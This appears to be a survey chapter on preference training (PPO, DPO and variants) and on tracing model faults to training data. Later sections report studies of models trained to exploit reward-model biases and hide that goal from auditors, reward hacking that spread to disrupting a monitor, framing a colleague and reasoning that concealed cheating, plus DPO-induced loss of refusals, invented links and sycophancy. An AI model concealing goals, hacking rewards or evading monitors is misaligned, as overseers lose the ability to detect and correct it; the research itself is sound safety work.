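PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. "Best of 1,024" samples 1,024 answers from the SFT model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers selected this way.

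Both columns rank the methods in the same order. Across eleven systems, the rank correlation between simulation and human judgment was 0.98. Some of these systems, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA without fine-tuning, were easy to rank. Among the models the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94. Those models all started from LLaMA 7B, and the prompts were fairly simple single requests, so the agreement may not extend to stronger models or long conversations.

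### Reward over-optimisation

The simulation also reproduced reward over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have started to get worse. With both human labels and noisy simulated labels, win rates rose at first and then fell as reward scores increased.

When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels, the decline disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results. The GPT-4 rater agreed with people about as often as the simulated pool did, but it was more consistent. A single label from it differed from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy simulated raters. Research on over-optimisation that relies on labels from one consistent model could therefore underestimate the problem.

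Realistic label noise is useful for comparing methods but bad for building an assistant. Human judges preferred a PPO model trained on the noisy labels to text-davinci-003 only 43% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred the SFT model it started from to text-davinci-003. When the labels came from the single GPT-4 prompt, they preferred the PPO model 50% of the time.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that performance under DPO and its variants also tends to rise and then fall as the model moves away from its starting point, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

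### Data, algorithm and reward model

In AlpacaFarm, DPO and PPO tied at 46.8% with simulated raters, and the team did not test DPO with people. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two more thoroughly. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, changed one component of preference training at a time, and tested each model on eleven benchmarks. With DPO as the algorithm, they tried 14 preference datasets, including these:

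| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
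| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspect scores | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The best and worst datasets differed by 9.5 points on average. Dataset size mattered little, since HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs. Safety collapsed after training on Chatbot Arena votes, which fits the later finding that the site's users often preferred the model that complied with a toxic request. No dataset changed the score for factual knowledge by more than a point.

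The team then trained PPO and DPO models on the same pairs from five of the datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with gains of 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and a loss of 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety gain came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, on which the PPO model scored 79.4 for safety and the DPO model 67.3. On each of the other four datasets, the two models' safety scores were within a point of each other.

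Improving the reward model had little effect on the assistant's overall average score. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the assistant's GSM8K score from 53 to 58, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mix of data raised that model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant's average fell slightly, to 61.6.

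Ivison and colleagues conclude that data matters most, followed by the algorithm and then the reward model. This order partly reflects the options they tried. Several of the 14 datasets were poor choices for a general assistant, while DPO and PPO were both established methods. Among the better datasets, the effects of data and algorithm were closer. UltraFeedback beat the next-best dataset by 1.8 points, and switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2. A later study, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), supports the emphasis on data. It used DPO throughout, and its curated mixture outperformed larger individual datasets.

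### Do newer variants beat DPO?

Researchers have published dozens of alternatives to DPO, often with results in which the new method wins. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave DPO and seven alternatives the same chance. They trained on Zephyr's two datasets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and for each method tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. With the best settings, Llama 3.1 8B achieved these win rates on ArenaHard:

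| Pairwise methods | Win rate | Pointwise methods | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, regardless of the gap. All four pairwise methods did better than all four pointwise ones. If the methods were ranked at random, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places about 1.4% of the time (1 in 70). Mistral 7B showed the same split, but results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama were mixed.

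Gorbatovski and colleagues report that after tuning, every method performed similarly to DPO or worse. SimPO's 2.5-point lead here doesn't clearly contradict them, because each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points. As in Tülu 3's tests, tuning had a larger effect than the choice among pairwise methods. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Adding and tuning one raised their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates by 3.5 and 8.3 points, respectively.

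In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested the results on GSM8K. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO scored highest, 4.1 points above DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Five runs per method are too few to rule out a real gain of this size, so the result does not show that the variants are equivalent to DPO.

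SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO in this test, but the choice of β may explain the gap. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, as the loss in Tülu 3 does, but Li used a β of 0.1 for SimPO, whereas the Tülu team used 5. However, with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same β of 0.1, SimPO had the highest score of the five methods tested, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO.

The change in ranking suggests that results from small models may not hold for larger ones, a problem for groups that can only afford to test methods on small models. Five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems. Much of the GSM8K difference may also come from answer format, since the grader required an exact match.

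### A public version of Anthropic's auditing target

In 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* described a game in which four teams investigated a model with a secret goal. Anthropic had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can test ways of finding or removing it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. Their team included people from the original study, so the work is more a public copy than an independent check.

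They first trained Llama on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for answers that recommend movies or use unnecessary decimal places. They then used DPO to reward the model for exploiting these biases. For each prompt, they generated several answers, counted how many relevant biases each one exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. Finally, they had Claude interrogate the model about its goal, and used another round of DPO to train the model to prefer answers that concealed the truth.

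The team had kept five biases out of the DPO data, so the model had encountered them only in the documents. DPO still made it exploit them more often. This suggests that the model had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models rather than separate habits. Fine-tuning only on the high-scoring answers generalised less well.

Before the final stage of training, automated questioning often got the model to confess. Afterwards it almost never did, but the test used the same procedure as the training. Two techniques the model had not been trained against give better evidence of concealment. In one, the model writes the user's side of a conversation, and in the other, it continues a third-person account of an assistant behaving strangely. In Anthropic's original study, these techniques exposed reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, but both rates were close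 to zero with the Llama version. The cause of the difference is unclear because Sheshadri and colleagues changed the base model and also used DPO where Anthropic used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Examining the model's activations was more promising. The team used a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on ordinary Llama. One feature was active both on the words where the model exploited a bias and on the documents describing the biases. But in ordinary Llama it responds mainly to scientific and technical text, and the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for. They did not run a new auditing game, so they could not tell whether an uninformed team would have found the goal from this feature.

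### Misalignment from reward hacking in Olmo

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model can make its program exit with a success code before any tests run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks in coding tasks also started to misbehave in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not tell whether the result was general or depended on Anthropic's private training methods.

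In March 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reported an attempt by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking. They used Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. Olmo was especially suitable because its developers had released checkpoints from before post-training, so the team could teach a model about reward hacks at that stage.

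The models worked on competitive programming problems in an environment with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the team trained the model on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes, then on 100,000 examples from Dolci, and gave no hints during reinforcement learning.

Reward hacking was fairly easy to reproduce. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned it under most settings. With documents, both Olmo models learned it and both GPT-OSS models failed to. Misalignment was much less consistent. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour in some of the Olmo runs that learned to hack:

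| Model and source of knowledge | Questions from earlier research | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
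| 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misalignment came from one test, on which two runs differing only in random seed were 26 points apart. The team also trained control models in the same way with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo trained on documents was significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the smaller model was weaker, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. The documents made the larger Olmo more misaligned even before reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its model. They may therefore account for some of the misalignment in the table.

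Differences in measurement complicate the comparison with Anthropic's results. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of the original six tests and replaced the judges for the other four. The original judges had counted gibberish, confusion and evasive answers as misaligned. Stricter judging makes sense for small models but will lower the measured rates of misalignment. The two sets of questions may also be insensitive to misalignment. When the team fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo on insecure code, an established way to cause misalignment, scores on those questions barely rose either.

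The team noticed that, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, Olmo more often exploited a loophole while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about exploiting the loophole and showed more misalignment elsewhere. Anthropic had not described this pattern. The team had only a few runs to compare and treats the connection as a hypothesis.

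The misalignment may have been weaker than in Anthropic's study for several reasons. With only three loopholes, a model may memorise each one without learning to cheat more generally. Open models may associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker representation of themselves as the one doing it. The team also left out DPO and character training. It released its environments, documents and some checkpoints, so other groups can test these explanations separately.

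### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Researchers usually create a model organism by fine-tuning a finished assistant on data that is all about one fault. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that this makes the fault unrealistically easy to detect. They ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and calculated the average change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

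d = average of [ h_after(x) − h_before(x) ]

where h is the list of activations in a middle layer and x is a piece of text. They then translated d into the words it most resembled, and also added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "options". When the team added d and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

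The study covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without it, which could send 50 prompts, did so in 39% of cases. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so a detection method that works on these model organisms may miss a fault that arises during normal training.

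Minder and colleagues think overfitting causes these traces. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by shifting its activations towards baking whatever the text is about. In support of this, cancelling the shift made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well.

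The objection applies to the public version of Anthropic's auditing target, whose first training stage used only documents about reward-model biases. It also applies to the Olmo experiment, where the team did not dilute the documents, though the experiment's main results concern behaviour rather than detection.

### The same fault planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the detection of a planted fault depends on how researchers planted it. They gave small OLMo 2 and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. In all, they trained 61 models.

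Six of the seven training methods started from a finished assistant. They used SFT on example conversations, SFT on synthetic documents, or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, integrated DPO, the team repeated OLMo 2's own DPO stage after working the quirk into its public preference data. This method is closer to how a fault might arise by accident, and is possible only when a developer has released the data.

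Stronger quirks are easier to find, whatever the training method, so the team adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in response to relevant prompts. It then tried to detect the quirks with four methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Even with this control, detection varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of methods changed from quirk to quirk. Integrated DPO was the most consistent, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and for steering, which adds the activation difference as the model writes. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference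 in four.

This conflicts with the advice from Minder and colleagues to mix in as much unrelated data as possible, possibly because their mixed models had sometimes learned the planted facts less well, which made the fault weaker. Szablewski and colleagues kept its strength roughly constant. The teams also used different detection methods, which could explain part of the disagreement.

The team made another 96 models by fine-tuning a clean model on the answers of one that already had the quirk, or that had instructions to act it out. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. The figures show how often activation oracles led to the correct quirk:

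| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a teacher trained with DPO after its normal post-training | 6.0% |

Training a student to imitate a DPO-trained teacher thus produced quirks at least as hard to find as those from integrated DPO, at far lower cost. The team suggests that synthetic training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, while the student's training data contains the quirk only within the teacher's ordinary answers. But a fault that is harder to find is not necessarily more realistic, and the study includes no naturally faulty model for comparison.

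The models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks were much simpler than deception. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the team checked this only for the baking quirk, which was hard to detect in any case. The strongest detection results came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a finished commercial model may not have.

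## Can a model's faults be traced to its preference data?

Some faults can be traced to preference data. In 2026, researchers identified preference pairs that had led OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests, and retraining without those pairs removed most of the behaviour. For other faults, such as giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, removing the most suspicious examples made almost no difference. All these faults arose in ordinary training, so the experiments aren't open to the objection that deliberately planted faults are too easy to find.

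### Harmful requests with a word limit

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) described the OLMo 2 case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (also circulated as *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They compared OLMo 2 7B's SFT checkpoint, from just before DPO, with its DPO checkpoint, from just after. Both refused plainly harmful requests. When the request also included an instruction about form, such as a word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refused but the DPO checkpoint often complied. On one request, the DPO checkpoint complied in 0 of 100 attempts without the word limit and 95 of 100 with it. The change was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

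To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri expressed both the change in behaviour and each training pair as a direction in the SFT model's activations. They began with 8,000 harmful requests written by xAI's Grok 4 and kept the 150 that produced a harmful answer only from the DPO checkpoint, and only with an added instruction about form. They then passed both checkpoints' answers through the SFT model and calculated

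b = average of [ h(x, DPO answer) − h(x, SFT answer) ]

where h(x, y) is the list of activations in one layer of the SFT model, averaged over the tokens of answer y to prompt x. For each pair in the DPO data, they calculated the corresponding difference:

d = h(x, chosen answer) − h(x, rejected answer)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity between b and d, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A high score means the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way that the model's answers changed during DPO.

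As a check, they added the vector b to the SFT model's activations as it generated text. The model became much more likely to answer harmful requests that came with an instruction about form, but hardly more likely to answer other harmful requests. The vector had therefore captured this particular fault rather than a general tendency to comply.

They then ranked all 378,000 pairs. The highest-ranked pairs, with scores of up to 0.59, mostly involved harmful or sexually explicit requests with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs involved similar requests, but the chosen answer refused and the rejected one complied. Some of those refusals were excessive, such as the refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

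### Retraining on altered data

A high score does not prove that a pair caused the fault, so Xiao and Aranguri altered the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured the harmful answers to 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
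| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs were 8% of the dataset. Removing them did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, but swapping their labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests a little more often.

Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that many of the labels, which came from GPT-4o's grades, were wrong. But training on swapped pairs would teach a model to refuse even if the original labels were correct. Several of the top pairs are responses to requests for crude comic fiction, and reasonable raters could disagree about whether a model should write it.

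There are also reasons to be cautious about the 84% figure. Twenty models had written the answers, and the team looked for the four whose chosen answers appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs. If all 20 had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, far more than 8%. Different ranking methods also picked out different sets of four models, so the experiment does not establish which models were at fault.

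Two other methods ranked the same pairs. In the first, GPT-5-mini judged how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The second used gradients, the adjustments that training would make to the parameters, to estimate how far each pair would push the model towards harmful answers. The vector method worked better than both when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when the team removed the fewest. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

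The $30 does not include building the vector. That required both checkpoints to answer each of 8,000 requests 100 times with an added instruction and 100 times without it, and GPT-5-mini to score the resulting 3.2 million answers. The comparison with the gradient method is fair because that method used the same 150 requests, but the judge needed only a short description of what to look for. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim about speed more generally. It shows that simple vector methods approximate a more elaborate gradient method and perform about as well, while running more than ten times faster.

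### Predicting what Dolci will teach

Xiao and Aranguri started from a fault they already knew about. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), also from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset before any training on it. Their main dataset was Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the resulting model. Movva's team had used the same tool on embeddings, but here the features come from the model that is about to undergo DPO. The team grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, such as one for discussions of Judaism and Christianity. It then ran 259,842 preference pairs through the model and calculated, for each pair and each cluster,

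u = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster

Suppose a cluster has four features related to refusing. In one pair, three of them are active only in the rejected answer and the fourth is active in both. Then u is −3/4, so this pair discourages refusal.

Next, the team sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic and compared the average u inside each group with the average outside it. They needed this comparison because chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of every kind. They sorted the pairs without using information about which answer was chosen, because that would have built the preference into the groups.

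Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's answers had changed. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts how answers to a given type of prompt will change, was less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the R² of 0.9 does not show how well the method would predict behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

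### Weakened safeguards, invented links and flattery about physics

The most serious fault was a loss of safety. In some Dolci pairs, the chosen answer complies with a dangerous request because the user presents it as fiction or a hypothetical question, while the rejected answer refuses. Bhalla and colleagues tested four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and all four refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a drop in excessive caution.

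According to Goodfire's research summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, the 70-billion-parameter model learned from Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. The problem therefore affects more than one dataset, and Tülu 3's developers had reported a lower safety average after DPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made both datasets, does not dispute the finding. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of the regression to individual Dolci pairs, and credits the public data and checkpoints for this.

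The version that starts from prompts uncovered faults that few people would have thought to test for:

- When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the model gave more links after DPO, and nearly all of them were invented.
- The model began to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Its scores on general tests of flattery and deference hardly changed.
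- It became keen to write a particular kind of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen answers described such scenes vividly, and the rejected ones politely declined.
- It became better at recognising which benchmark a test question came from.

General benchmarks would probably have missed the fault in physics, because it is too narrow to change an average score much. Predicting it from the data is better than waiting for users to find it.

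### Which repairs worked?

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. They removed whole examples or only the tokens that showed the trait. They also used steering, which shifts the model's activations during training, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the trait to the training prompts. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which is absent when people use it. Reward shaping changes the reward itself:

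r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here, s measures how strongly answer y shows the trait, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If an answer was chosen mainly because it has the trait, the penalty removes much of the training signal from that comparison. Reversing the sign of λ encourages the trait instead.

To test the repairs on faults with a known cause, the team planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B by altering the data for 5% of the prompts in both SFT and DPO. One trait was bringing up goblins, which the model then did in about half of its answers on standard tests. The repairs substantially reduced the planted traits, although removing tokens was less reliable for broad ones such as cheerfulness. This was an easier task than repairing an unknown fault, because the researchers knew what they had planted and used separate examples of each trait to build a detector for it.

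Results on Dolci's own faults were mixed. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Unlike filtering, which can only remove what the data would teach, reward shaping with a larger λ can make a model safer than it was before DPO. Invented links became significantly less common but remained more common than before DPO. The improvements on flattery about physics, the fan fiction and benchmark recognition were not statistically significant.

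Bhalla's team suspects that these faults overlap too much with other things the model is learning. A simpler experiment on formatting supports this. When the researchers penalised one element, such as bold type, the model often also used fewer tables and emoji. The fan fiction persisted even after the team removed matching DPO pairs, and the SFT data contained a much larger group of similar stories. A fault that appears after DPO may therefore come partly from an earlier stage.

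Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It has built the method into Silico, its platform for developing models, and ends its summary by inviting readers to sign up for early access. Goodfire does acknowledge in the summary that the repairs for links and physics were only partial.

### Olmo's values from one checkpoint to the next

Working separately, Sun, Conmy and Engels found the same loss of safety with a different test when they followed Olmo 3 7B Instruct through its training in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026). Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues had also traced values through post-training in *Value Drifts* (2025), and noted that most earlier research looked only at finished models.

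Sun and colleagues asked Olmo nearly 44,000 questions that each force a choice between two values, such as sensitivity to trauma and pursuit of a goal. A model judge rated how strongly Olmo's answers favoured each value, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank 265 values from the results. Values related to safety rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO. The ranking changed little during RLVR, the final stage.

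The team also predicted the changes during DPO without running the training, by measuring how well the differences between chosen and rejected answers aligned with a direction for each value. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. However, according to a summary from MATS, the research programme that hosted the work, most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. The method may therefore have predicted one broad shift in refusal rather than hundreds of separate changes in values.

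*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a longer account of the work, raises a problem for any method that ranks training examples. Every dataset has a highest-scoring pair and a lowest-scoring pair, and the two may have opposite effects on the model. Finding the highest-scoring pair does not explain why it had more influence than the lowest-scoring one.

In another of the team's experiments, DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF made Olmo less safe, although the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The likely reason is that even the chosen answers, which early Anthropic models had written, were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. Xiao and Aranguri's score compares only the two answers in a pair, so it would wrongly count such pairs as pushing the model towards safety.

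### When filtering changes little

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), applied the same idea to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They added a small set of parameters to the Olmo 3 7B base model and trained them on about 25,000 examples from Dolci, roughly 1% of one of its SFT sets. They then looked at seven behaviours that had become more common: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

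For each behaviour, researchers used several methods to rank the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. This generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Refusal was the one clear exception. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to a model trained only on coding problems brought it back.

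To check that their ranking methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the risky advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. They then removed half of the mixture in several ways:

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
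|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained to recognise the behaviour | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The best methods can find harmful data when it forms a distinct part of the training set. The gradient method removed more risky examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so some examples must have mattered more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also uses attribution to adjust this kind of misalignment.

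Two further experiments suggest why filtering failed on the other behaviours. The team deleted all the asterisks that mark bold type from the training data, but the model used bold in just as many answers. When the team trained the base model only on coding problems, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides, though neither behaviour has any obvious connection to code.

Rosser and Lee think the base model probably already had most of these habits. The instructions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's late pretraining phase included data from Tülu 3. On this view, almost any training that makes the model act as an assistant brings the habits out together. To test this, they took answers from the published Olmo 3 Think model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had the base model continue. It usually showed the same habit, except for refusal and validating feelings, which SFT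 seems to have taught.

Filtering worked somewhat better when the team started from a checkpoint before the late pretraining phase, which fits this explanation. But the phrase about feelings doesn't fit it well, because the model seems to have learned it in SFT and filtering still failed to remove it. Many examples may each have contributed slightly to the model learning the phrase.

The experiment was also much smaller than Olmo's real training. Only 49% of the small model's answers were usable assistant responses, compared with 98% for the published model. Many of the measured changes may therefore reflect how often the model responded as an assistant at all, which would hide the effect of removing particular examples.

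### Preference pairs or the kind of behaviour?

Xiao and Aranguri filtered preference pairs, and Rosser and Lee filtered example answers. Behaviours might be easier to trace to pairs because each pair isolates a difference between two answers. But the two teams also studied different behaviours, and filtering changed refusal in both experiments. Neither team tested a broad habit learned from preference pairs.

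Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when challenged. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO model 32% of the time. The team ranked the DPO data by Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 pairs, but the model gave in about as often as before.

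| Training data | Refusing or complying with harmful requests | Broad habits |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Filtering reduced refusal | Filtering usually did no better than random removal |
| Preference pairs | Filtering cut harmful compliance by 63% | Filtering did not stop the model from giving in to users |

The kind of behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the format of the data. A refusal is visible in a single answer, so a method can find the examples that contain one. Blank and colleagues found no example in Dolci's preference data of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in all 11, both answers did what the user asked. The chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

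Olmo's tendency to give in to users came from the choice of models that wrote the answers in its preference data. In nearly half of Dolci's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, following the delta learning method. The 32B model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. An Olmo model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels lowered this to 0.6%.

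To test whether this held for other models, Blank's team trained Olmo on answers from 15 pairs of models. It predicted how often each student would give in from

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the models behind the chosen and rejected answers gave in. This single number explained 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). The signal was so widely spread that 75,000 randomly selected pairs were enough to produce the full effect. A filter would have to remove most of the dataset to prevent it.

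The format of the data still had some effect. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that learn from better and worse answers produced at least as large an increase as DPO. So preference training can strengthen a diffuse habit, even though the habit is no easier to trace to particular pairs.

Bhalla's team, by contrast, found little change in general sycophancy after DPO. It used other tests and a different base model, and its SFT model already scored high on those tests. Blank's team measured only whether a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, and the students it trained all had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two teams' results are compatible if DPO affects the tendency to abandon correct answers more than it affects flattery or deference in general.

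Filtering individual tokens may sometimes work where removing whole examples fails. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that token filtering worked much better in experiments where a student model learns a teacher's trait from data with no visible sign of it. In Bhalla's experiments, token filtering also worked well on formatting but was less reliable for broad traits.

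For a fault like giving in to users, Blank and colleagues recommend changing which models write the answers, so that the chosen and rejected answers come from models with similar rates of the fault. Their test on Tülu 3 supports this. In the original recipe, GPT-4o chose between answers from many models, and DPO slightly reduced how often the assistant gave in. When they kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, the rate more than doubled.

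## What do teacher models and base models bring into an experiment unseen?

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can pick up the teacher's refusals, name and even favourite animal. A base model may already have memorised test questions, or have habits from pretraining that almost any later training draws out. Researchers can mistake the effects of either model for those of their alignment method. For example, Qwen models became much better at mathematics after training on random rewards.

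### Inherited refusals

A researcher might fine-tune a base model on an assistant's conversations, apply a new safety method, and find that the model refuses harmful requests. The method may have taught it to refuse, or it may have copied the assistant. The imitation models of 2023 learned to refuse the way ChatGPT does without any safety method. To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs a second model trained on the same conversations without the safety method.

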